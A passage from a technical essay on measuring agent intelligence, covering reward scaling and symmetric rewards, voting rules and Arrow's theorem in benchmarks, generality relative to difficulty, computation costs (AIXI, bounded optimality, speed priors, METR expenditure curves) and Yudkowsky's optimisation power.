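Using this formula involves a value judgement. Suppose that a random agent gets 0.4 in A, where the best possible value is 0.9, and 0.1 in B and C, where the best possible value is 1. The specialist's rescaled values are 1.00, 0.11 and 0.11, and the generalist's are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.44, so the specialist now leads by an average of 0.41 to 0.36. The formula stretches differences in A more than those in B and C because skill makes less difference to the reward in A. In effect, using it assumes that going from random to perfect behaviour is worth the same in every environment, whether that is a card game for pennies or an operating theatre. Some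 users would accept this assumption for lack of anything better.

The formula also has no lower limit. On the playground slide, where a random agent gets 0.225 and the best possible agent gets 0.33, the one-step learner's 0.08 becomes about −1.3. An environment where skill makes almost no difference can produce enormous negative scores.

In most interesting environments, nobody knows the best achievable value either, so test designers tend to scale scores against those of the agents being tested. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. Its overall score divides each result by the average result on that task. The units cancel, but each agent's score now depends on the other agents. With only the specialist and the generalist in the test, the averages are 0.70 in A and 0.35 in B and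 C, and the generalist leads by 1.19 to 0.81. If two agents that score 0 in A and 1 in both B and C are added, the averages change to 0.35 in A and 0.675 in B and C, and the specialist moves ahead of the generalist by 1.05 to 0.97.

### Reward and punishment

The zero point can affect behaviour as well as scores. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) compares a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars with one that always pays between −1 and 0. A player who must keep playing should play both the same way, but one who may leave should never leave the first and should leave the second at once. The earlier result that constants cancel therefore holds only if the agent cannot end the game early.

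Legg and Hutter allow only rewards from 0 to 1, so even a random agent collects some reward. Legg and Veness set its expected score to zero by starting each environment's program with a bit that determines whether all the rewards change sign. Alexander and Hutter develop the theory behind this, allowing rewards from −1 to 1 and giving every environment a dual with the same rules but opposite rewards. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign. The dual agent therefore takes the same actions in the dual environment as the original agent does in the original environment, but gets the opposite rewards, so its value is the negative of the original's.

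They call a reference machine symmetric if each environment's program is exactly as long as its dual's. Any ordinary machine can be made symmetric by starting every program with one of two keywords, "POS" or "NEG". On such a machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores:

$$\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must equal its own negative and is therefore 0. In the coin game with fair coins, "always guess one" has a value of 0.50 in the original game and −0.50 in the dual, where right guesses cost money. A learner can do better by guessing "one" in the original and "two" in the dual, which would average (0.50 − 0.25)/2, or 0.125. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* extends the result to all weighted intelligence measures by showing that if a measure gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual, it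 must also give opposite scores to every agent and its dual.

Symmetry rules out Leike and Hutter's reference machine, on which "do nothing" scores close to the maximum, because that policy always scores 0 on a symmetric machine. But symmetry still allows a policy that is only slightly less trivial to score highly. For example, an environment could start with a reward of 0.01, then give 0.99 for "down" and −0.99 for "up". Its dual would start with −0.01, then give 0.99 for "up" and −0.99 for "down". If these two environments have by far the shortest programs, an agent that chooses its action from the sign of the first reward and ignores everything afterwards scores close to 1.

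Learners don't always score above zero either. In the alternation game, the one-step learner collects about 0.18. In the dual game, where each change of action is punished, it loses about 0.25 under the same assumptions, because after its first punished change it usually changes back and is punished again. Its average over the two games is therefore slightly below the random agent's, which is exactly zero.

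The symmetric score has a strange consequence for someone choosing an agent. Deep Blue tries to win at chess regardless of the rewards it receives, so it scores exactly 0, the same as a program that moves at random. As before, this is because the score counts winning and losing at chess equally as goals.

Alexander and Hutter also discuss using the absolute value of the score. They treat it as equally valid as the signed score, but as a measure of the ability to reach extremes rather than of performance. Someone who answers every question on a true-or-false test wrongly must know the answers, and an owner could make use of an agent that reliably seeks punishment by reversing its rewards. But the owner has to know the sign of the score before reversing the rewards, and on some symmetric machines no program can work out the sign from the agent's code.

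### Letting the environments vote

All these repairs are attempts to find a common unit of reward. The election among environments in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* doesn't need one, because it ignores the size of an agent's lead. In the paper, Samuel Alexander argues that the size of a lead carries no information, since every environment has a twin that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

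The list of winning groups has to be an ultrafilter, which means that it meets four conditions:

- The empty group doesn't win.
- Adding environments to a winning group leaves it winning.
- The environments that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- For every group, either the group itself or all the remaining environments win.

The third condition rules out cycles. If agent X beats Y in one winning group of environments and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z in every environment that belongs to both groups, and those shared environments also form a winning group.

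The same condition explains why the method fails for a finite set. With three environments A, B and C, either A wins alone or B and C win together. If B and C win together, then either B wins alone or A and C also win together. In the latter case C wins alone, because it is the overlap of the two winning pairs. A single environment therefore decides every comparison. An ordinary majority avoids this by letting any two of the three win, but the three possible pairs have no environment in common, so cycles become possible. Suppose a rival with values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 joins the specialist and the generalist. The generalist beats the specialist in B and C, the specialist beats the rival in A and B, and the rival beats the generalist in A and C.

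Alexander also considers a team that acts as its first member if the first observation is an even number and as its second member otherwise. He proves that under any such comparison rule, replacing both members with better ones makes the team better. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because a member may owe its high score to environments in which the other member acts for the team. The result holds because either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning group. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on how the agents do in the other group, which few users would want.

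### Arrow's theorem

The trouble with majority voting is an instance of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Consider rules that rank three or more agents and use only their order in each of two or more environments. Arrow showed that, with finitely many environments, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking without cycles for every possible combination of orders.
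- If one agent does better than another in every environment, it ranks higher.
- The order of two agents depends only on how each environment orders those two.
- No single environment always decides.

A majority vote fails the first condition, and most benchmarks that use ranks fail the third. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) illustrates the second failure with three models ranked on nine tasks. From best to worst, the order is 1-2-3 on four tasks, 2-3-1 on three, and 3-1-2 on two. If a model gets a point for each model it beats on each task, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 points and model 3 has 7. Then a fourth model is added, making the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-4-3-1 and 3-1-2-4. The original three models are still in the same order on every task, but model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 points to 16.

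Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Zhang and Hardt show that averages are unstable for the reason given at the start of this section. If half the labels in a yes-or-no task are replaced with random ones, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.7 and 0.6. The order stays the same, but the gap halves, so the task has less influence on the average. They measured how far such irrelevant changes could disturb the rankings of seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more differently the tasks ranked the models, the less stable the overall ranking was. No benchmark had a better trade-off between task diversity and stability than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats a single task and one that ranks models at random. If this pattern extends to formal measures, an average over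 all computable environments should be very unstable, because for any two different agents, some environments favour one and some favour the other.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the trouble arises in practice. It uses published results for 23 older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and treats measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three models and three measures produced a cycle. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. When models were ordered by average rank, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

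These searches targeted problem cases, so they show that such cases are possible more than that they are frequent. Across many other combinations of models and measures, a majority vote gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Economists have long known one reason the ranking can be consistent. If the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction, a majority vote among an odd number of measures never produces a cycle. With three measures of accuracy, such an arrangement was almost always possible. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was possible in only 40% of cases, although the vote still gave a consistent ranking in 81%.

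Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for such structure first. If there is no consistent ranking, an evaluator can check whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine-learning collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single model that beat all the others. A user who needs only one agent can therefore often choose one even when a complete ranking is impossible.

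Lanctot and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each agent a probability instead of a rank. It picks the lottery over agents that no other lottery beats in expected vote margin. An agent that beats all the others gets probability 1. In the cycle of specialist, generalist and rival, each gets 1/3. The rule also isn't affected by near-copies of an agent, which can distort the Elo ratings used by chess federations. Lanctot and colleagues tested nine voting rules on the results of eight learning programs across 54 Atari games. No two games ranked the programs in the same order, but all nine rules put a program called Rainbow first. An alternative method called Nash averaging, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the tasks, based its ranking on only four of the games and produced a four-way tie.

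Voting suits evaluators who have no common unit for their measures. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes it for language benchmarks, on the grounds that a mean treats all measures as quantities of one kind. *Metritocracy* (2025) uses voting theory to shorten a benchmark, by choosing a subset of measures that still represents every large enough group of measures that rank the same agent near the top.

But voting discards the size of each lead, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge, and a user may need that information. Suppose that the units in the running example are meaningful and that A has a probability of 0.45. Weighted voting favours the generalist because it wins in B and C, whose combined probability is 0.55. The specialist has the higher expected value, 0.515 against 0.50, because its lead in A is larger than the generalist's in B and C. The two methods disagree whenever the probability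 of A lies between 3/7 and 1/2. Measures based on how rare an agent's results are also avoid units, but they have different drawbacks.

### What one number leaves out

Even with perfect units, an average hides where an agent succeeds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives an idea of how much is lost for current AI agents. It finds the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between systems. This combination accounts for 67.1% of the variation across whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% across the individual tasks inside them.

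One could report the spread of an agent's scores alongside their average. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) describes two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The variance is 0.002 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the first looks far more general.

Variance is a poor measure of generality. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, notes that scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 have a higher variance than 3, 3, 2 and 3, although they are the same results in different units. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects this, but fails when scores can be negative. If agents can only pass or fail each task, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean. And if tasks differ in difficulty, a sensible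 agent should do better on the easy ones, so similar scores on all tasks would be suspicious.

The 2018 notes therefore define generality relative to difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve, and its generality is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad m = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2m - \Psi^2}} .$$

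Spread is zero when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. One agent solves all tasks up to 5 and none above, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50% of the tasks and have a capability of 5. For the first, $m$ is 12.5, so the spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ and the generality is infinite. For the second, $m$ is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ and the generality is 0.2. A user can rely on the first agent for any task below 5, but the second has a 50% chance of success on any task, as far as the user can tell without knowing which kinds it can solve.

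This differs from Goertzel's breadth, which is highest when successes are spread evenly, and it can contradict our labels. Suppose A, B and C are three difficulty bands, each one unit wide, and the values are shares of tasks solved. If A is the easiest band, the specialist's spread is 0.9 and the generalist's is 1.5, so the specialist is more general. If A is the hardest band, the specialist's spread rises to 1.9 and the generalist is more general. The measure needs a scale of difficulty, but no weights for individual tasks and no other agents for comparison. Stretching part of that scale changes both measured capability and generality, just as changing the units in A changed the average.

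## Counting the cost of computation

The Legg–Hutter score ignores how long an agent takes to answer, but an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty is of little use if each answer takes a year. This fault is easy to confuse with two others that also concern computation. The score is incomputable, and so is AIXI, the agent with the highest score. The incomputable score is a problem for people who evaluate agents, the incomputability of AIXI for people who build them, and the neglect of delays for people who buy them. Fixing one problem can leave the other two unsolved.

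### How far out of reach AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, asked whether a program could at least approach AIXI's choices. They require any ideal agent to be limit computable, meaning that some program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has done so. AIXI, as usually defined, fails this test, and they consider any ideal that fails it useless as a guide to practical research.

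One reason is that two actions can have equal value. A program can keep improving its estimates of the two values, but no finite amount of computing can confirm that they are equal, so it may switch between the actions forever. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action is clearly ahead. The other reason is that the usual formula for long-run value counts only futures in which the environment never stops, and a different formula removes that difficulty. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a nearly optimal agent that is limit computable. But its program never indicates when its current answer is good enough, so it doesn't help a buyer who has a deadline.

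### A table that imitates AIXI

Leaving computation out of the measure would still matter if AIXI were computable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* illustrates this by proving that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to any agent, computable or not.

The proof uses a lookup table. If two agents act alike for the first $k$ steps, their values in any environment can differ only through the rewards that come later. With a discount factor $\gamma$, those later rewards have a share $\gamma^k$ of the total weight, so

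$$|\Upsilon(\pi_1) - \Upsilon(\pi_2)| \le \gamma^{k}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.01, 90 steps are enough, because $0.95^{90}$ is about 0.0099. The imitator looks up AIXI's action for each of the first 90 steps and can take any action afterwards.

The table needs an entry for every history that the agent might meet. If the environment can respond in two ways at each step, there is one history before the first action, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. Over 90 steps, the total is $2^{90} - 1$ entries, or about $10^{27}$. With two possible actions, each entry takes one bit, and the table takes up about 150 trillion terabytes. For a tolerance of 0.1, 45 steps are enough, and that table would fit on a large hard drive. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 with a tolerance of 0.01 increases the number of steps to 459.

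The theorem proves only that these tables exist. Nobody could fill them in, because that would require knowing what AIXI does. AIXI still scores slightly higher than any table, because no computable agent reaches the maximum exactly. But the metric ranks the 90-step table above every agent that scores more than 0.01 below AIXI, and the table's size and search time don't affect its score.

Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a huge table, as long as it succeeds in many environments. In their view, a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They argue that if limits on computation are unavoidable, a definition of intelligence doesn't need to mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines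 were intelligent. This is a reasonable view of what "intelligence" means, but a buyer also has to consider whether the agent will run on the available hardware and how long it takes to answer.

### The best program for a given machine

The framework of agents and environments doesn't account for the time an agent takes to choose an action, because the environment waits for each one. Russell and Subramanian remove the wait by separating an agent's program from its behaviour. Their machine $M$ runs a program $l$ for one short time step, then outputs an action and receives the next observation. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine does nothing or repeats its previous action. Slow thinking therefore becomes part of the agent's behaviour and can be penalised like any other mistake.

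In this framework, being computable is different from being feasible. A behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right actions, but feasible on $M$ only if some program produces them at the right moments. Searching every chess game to the end eventually gives the best move, but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Perfect play under tournament rules is therefore not feasible on an ordinary computer. A bounded-optimal program is the best of those that the machine can run:

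$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs for $M$ and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is a program's expected value over the designer's probabilities for the environments. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for $2^{26}$ bits, and so for $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. The number is enormous but finite, so at least one of the programs has the highest expected result in tournament chess. Nobody knows which one.

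The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. In an example by Russell and Subramanian, an agent has three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has exactly 8 seconds, it should use the 7-second rule, for a value of 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time in only 30% of cases and averages 0.21, while the 5-second rule finishes in half the cases and averages 0.25. An evaluator who recorded only the quality of the answers would rank the 7-second rule first in both situations.

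$V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ gives a user the comparison they need if the probabilities and the machine are their own. But a ranking made for one machine may not hold on a faster one, where a slow program can catch up. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. This makes results less dependent on the hardware, just as computer scientists ignore constant factors when comparing sorting methods. Constant factors still matter to a buyer, because a computer four times as fast costs more.

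### Limits inside the Legg–Hutter score

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) combines bounded optimality with the Legg–Hutter score. Its score keeps a universal distribution over environments but considers only agents that use at most $\tilde t$ computation steps per turn and $\tilde l$ bits of memory. The memory must hold both the agent's program and any data it stores.

In each turn the agent receives only the latest observation. Within the limits, it must produce an action and also the program that will run in the next turn. An agent that wants to remember an observation has to write it into that program. It may also replace its program with a better one, so the score rewards agents that improve themselves as well as agents that act well. If the agent exceeds a limit, default values take the place of its output. Its value satisfies

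$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(h, a, o_t) + V(\pi_{t+1}, (h, a, o_t))\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $\rho$ the distribution over environments, $u$ the utility of a history and $\gamma_t$ the weight of turn $t$.

The limits rule out the giant table. A computer with 64 gigabytes of memory holds $2^{39}$ bits. A table of AIXI's actions for 38 steps would fill half of that, and the theorem then guarantees only that the agent's score is within about 0.14 of AIXI's. To do better, the agent has to compress what it knows into a program that works out its actions, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

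The best agent is now an ordinary program. Only finitely many programs fit into $\tilde l$ bits, so one of them has the highest score, and any machine of the right size can run it. But as Orseau and Ring point out, the definition is still uncomputable. To find the best program, an evaluator would need the weights in $\rho$, which again depend on the shortest programs for the environments. They allow $\rho$ to be an accurate model of the real world instead, although they doubt that anyone has one. With a computable model and a finite lifetime, someone could in principle test every program, but far too many fit on even the 8-megabyte computer. They then let the environment itself run the agent, which changes what counts as an agent.

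Fixed limits are also a crude way to account for computation. An agent gets no credit for using 1% of its allowance instead of all of it, but it loses its turn if it needs one step more than the limit. This suits timed chess or a spacecraft with one small processor, but not someone who pays for computing by the hour.

### Giving slow environments less weight

Limits on the agent do nothing about the cost of simulating the environments, which has no upper bound under the universal distribution. Leonid Levin's complexity measure, $Kt$, adds running time to program length:

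$$Kt(x) = \min_p \bigl\{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p, x) \,\bigr\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ and $t(p,x)$ the time it takes to produce $x$. Schaul and colleagues' complexity for games has the same form. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable. Once someone has found a program with a total of 40, only programs with a lower total could beat it. There are finitely many of these, and each has a known time limit. With Kolmogorov complexity, a shorter program that is still running might yet produce $x$, and nobody can say how long to wait.

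Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a probability distribution, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). The prior starts from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $l$ gets $2^{i-l}$ steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and has half the probability, so everything that takes longer than $t$ steps to compute has a combined probability of at most about $1/t$.

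Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant that simply divides a program's usual weight by its running time. They also show that Schmidhuber's version is the same, up to a constant factor, except that it counts every bit of length twice:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

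The difference can determine a ranking. Suppose environment A has a 10-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) steps, and environment B has a 20-bit program that takes 32 steps.

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | First in a test on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal distribution | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-20}$ | Specialist |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-25}$ | Generalist |
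| Schmidhuber's speed prior | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-45}$ | Specialist |

A speed prior makes the simulations feasible if the evaluator skips the longest draws. Schmidhuber describes drawing from the prior by tossing a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes $i$ tosses, letting the program run for up to $2^i$ steps. The average allowance is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \ldots$, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and grows without limit. If the evaluator skips every draw that needs more than 20 tosses, the average falls to 20 steps. The skipped draws have a total probability of about one in a million, so leaving them out changes the score by no more than that. An evaluator cannot do the same calculation for the universal distribution, because no program can work out, for every tolerance, how long the evaluator would have to wait.

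The speed priors are themselves slow to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant makes few errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the length. The predictor therefore can't run in polynomial time itself. If it did, another program could run it and print the opposite of each prediction. The predictor would then get every symbol wrong on a sequence printed in polynomial time. An agent that used the prior to plan its actions would have to do this slow computation, but an evaluator can sample environments instead of calculating their weights.

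The more serious objection is that a user should give an environment more weight because it is likely, not because it takes little computing to simulate. Schmidhuber argues that our world is likely to be fast to compute, because whoever or whatever computes it presumably has limited resources too. He accepts the consequences, including a prediction that a short, fast program determines when a neutron decays, which physicists regard as random. A user who doesn't share these beliefs has no reason to adopt the weights, except to save the evaluator money. A hospital with a thousand patients takes much more computing to simulate than a board game, so a speed prior further reduces its already negligible weight.

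These weightings also count only the environment's computation. The giant table still pays nothing for its size.

### Subtracting the cost from the result

Someone who pays for computing can treat the expense like any other loss. Russell and Subramanian do this for tasks where time has a fixed cost $c$ per second, such as consulting a lawyer or keeping a taxi waiting. The best rule then maximizes $q - ct$, where $q$ is the quality of its result and $t$ its running time. They note that a constant cost can only be an approximation for short periods, because utility can't fall forever.

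With equal weights for A, B and C, the generalist leads the specialist by 0.50 to 0.43. If we deduct 0.05 from the specialist's score for computation and 0.20 from the generalist's, the specialist leads by 0.38 to 0.30. The order changes once the generalist's deduction exceeds the specialist's by about 0.07. If the generalist needs four times as much computation, this happens when the specialist's deduction passes 0.022. When the deductions reach 0.125 for the specialist and 0.50 for the generalist, the generalist's score falls to zero, the same as running nothing.

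Real agents can often choose how much of a resource to use, so a single amount is not enough to describe them. A July 2026 note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts instead from a curve $s_A(x)$, which gives the agent's score on a task when it may use up to $x$ of a resource. The resource can be money, time or the amount of text the model processes. A second curve, $s_H(x)$, does the same for a person. Evaluators usually report the score at a single value of $x$, which works well if the curve soon levels off but can mislead if the score keeps rising.

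The result can depend heavily on how the curves are reduced to a single number, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person earns one point for every $20 of paid work. One agent scores 48 points after spending $10 and never improves. Another scores 40 points for $10 and gains 10 more each time its budget grows tenfold.

| | Agent that levels off | Agent that keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| Score for $10 | 48 | 40 |
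| Score for $1,000 | 48 | 60 |
| Cost of 45 points | $10 | $32 |
| Human cost of the score reached for $100 | $960 | $1,000 |
| Largest saving compared with a person | $950 | about $900 |
| Highest budget at which it matches a person | $960 | about $1,220 |

All these quantities appear in the note. The fourth row converts the agent's score into an equivalent expenditure, the amount a person would have to spend to achieve the same:

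$$x_{\text{equiv}} = s_H^{-1}\bigl(s_A(\bar x)\bigr),$$

where $\bar x$ is the agent's budget. The last row is what METR calls the expenditure horizon. It ranks the improving agent first, while the largest saving ranks it second, although both rows use the same curves.

A user can settle the matter by stating what a point is worth. METR defines an expenditure-adjusted score $\hat s$ as the score that would be just as good, if it came free, as using the agent with the best possible budget:

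$$U(\hat s, 0) = \max_{x \ge 0} U\bigl(s_A(x), x\bigr).$$

If a point is worth $20, the agent that levels off has an adjusted score of 47.5 and the other has 45. If a point is worth $200, the scores are about 48 and 55. The ranking reverses at about $37 a point. Ranking the agents by largest saving gives the same order as valuing points at $20, because the saving is measured against a person who charges $20 a point. Human-equivalent measures therefore also include a price set by the cost of human work.

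METR describes limits to these comparisons. If an agent is better than people at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value, although the ratio between its cost and theirs for the same score is still meaningful. Budgets also change behaviour. Someone with a week for a task works differently from someone with a day, so an evaluator can't always read the score for a small budget from the early part of a long run. Spending should include everything the agent uses, such as the cost of its experiments.

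The comparison also depends on whether a user can repeat an attempt. METR describes a measure by Erol and colleagues, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If the values in the running example are probabilities of success, attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a failure, this measure gives the average cost of one success. For the specialist, that is 0.05/0.9 (about 0.06) in A and 0.05/0.2 (0.25) in B and C. For the generalist, it is 0.20/0.5 (0.40) in every environment. The specialist therefore costs less per success in all three, even though the generalist is more than twice as likely to succeed at the first attempt in B and C. The measure is useless for tasks such as surgery, where nobody can start again after a failure.

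### One price for everyone?

A metric that subtracts the cost of computation needs a price for it, and an evaluator who wants a single ranking would like to use the same price for all users. Anyone can look up the market price of an hour on a certain machine, but that price doesn't determine how much a point of score is worth, and the order of the two agents in the table depends on that value. Users also don't all pay the market price. Extra computation costs the owner of an idle data centre almost nothing, but it matters a great deal on a phone with a nearly empty battery. The relative prices of resources differ too, because some users are short of memory and others are short of time.

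Market prices also change. METR quotes research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance costs more and more. A ranking that uses this year's prices may therefore be wrong next year, even if the agents and tasks stay the same.

The forum post *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs* treats computation as a measure of ability instead of a cost, and proposes comparing language models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. It likens this unit to a local currency, which measures wealth well enough in one place at one time, and limits it to models with the same general design. Even among these, according to the post, a small model with good final training can compete with one that used about 100 times as much computation. For someone choosing an agent, however, the operations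 are an expense, so a model that achieves the same with fewer of them is the better choice.

Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct a single program for users with different deadlines. It runs, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence does at least as well at any deadline as the best program for that deadline does on the original machine. In the example with three rules, it reaches a quality of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, when the best sequence for an uncertain deadline on the slower machine has reached only 0.2. If answers lose value with delay, the program also has to know when to stop. The right moment depends on how quickly they lose value, so users have to supply a target quality that reflects this.

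An evaluator can publish each agent's results at several levels of resource use and let users apply their own prices. If one agent does at least as well as another at every level, users can compare them without prices. If their performance curves cross, different users have good reasons to choose different agents, and a single ranking would be wrong for some of them. Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence instead includes resource prices in the measure, so each set of prices produces its own ranking.

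## Scoring agents by how rare their results are

Adding up rewards requires a common unit. One family of measures avoids needing one by measuring how improbable a result as good as the agent's would be without the agent. If only one outcome in a thousand is as good, that fraction is the same whether the rewards are in dollars or cents. Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence applies a similar idea to policies, without fixing the agent's goal in advance.

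### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the agent's own ranking of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power of an outcome $x$ is how improbable, in bits, an equally good or better one would be by default:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the chance of getting the second best or better is 2/8, so an agent that achieves the second best scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9. Each additional bit doubles the average number of tries a random search would need to do as well.

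In 2023 the forum user mattmacdermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel examined this measure in two posts, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and *Optimisation Measures*. They score an action with an uncertain result by averaging the optimisation power of its possible outcomes. This average is above zero even without an agent, since a random draw from the eight outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average.

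This score depends only on the order of the outcomes and how often a random agent does as well, so halving the rewards in environment A can no longer change a ranking. Suppose a random agent does as well as the specialist with probability 1/4 in A and 1/2 in B and C, and as well as the generalist with probability 1/2 in A and 1/16 in B and C. The specialist then scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits and the generalist 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. If the probability of matching the specialist in A were 1/4,096, the specialist would score 12 bits there and lead by 14 to 9.

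### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so optimisation power alone isn't enough. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which is powerful only at chess. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He includes "efficient" to rank natural selection below human engineers. Natural selection works in many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it relies on trial and error in real organisms.

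Yudkowsky first proposed measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky concedes that the method is naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The method gives both the same score, 40 bits per trillion operations. But an 80-bit result is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as rare as a 40-bit one, so a random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to find it. The second mind needed only twice as many operations as the first.

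Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs. METR's curves of score against spending are a simple example. Yudkowsky replied that this leaves open how to value the inputs and outputs, especially for an observer who doesn't know the system's goals. He accepted that there may be only a partial order, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

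The term "cross-domain" raises a similar problem. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which domains to include, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out averaging over all of them. Yudkowsky doesn't list the domains or give them weights, so an evaluator who wants a single score for several domains still has to choose the environments.

### What would have happened anyway

Optimisation power depends on the default distribution, and it is often unclear what that should be. For example, a friend might drive a visitor to the airport past ten junctions, with three possible turns at each and only one route that leads there. If the default is a driver who turns at random, arriving takes almost 16 bits of optimisation. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* quotes Abram Demski, who calls such a baseline artificial. The visitor expects to arrive whichever way the friend turns next, because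 the friend knows the way. To construct the default, the visitor has to forget the friend's competence while keeping every other belief. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would first need a way to detect agents.

An evaluator with two known agents can choose a default, such as the random agent, but the choice can change which of the two ranks higher. Suppose a cheap program always achieves 0.5 in B and C and does no better than the random agent in A. With that program as the default, results of 0.2 and 0.5 in B and C earn 0 bits. The generalist's total falls from 9 bits to 1 and the specialist's from 4 to 2, so the specialist now leads. This default makes sense for a buyer who already owns the cheap program.

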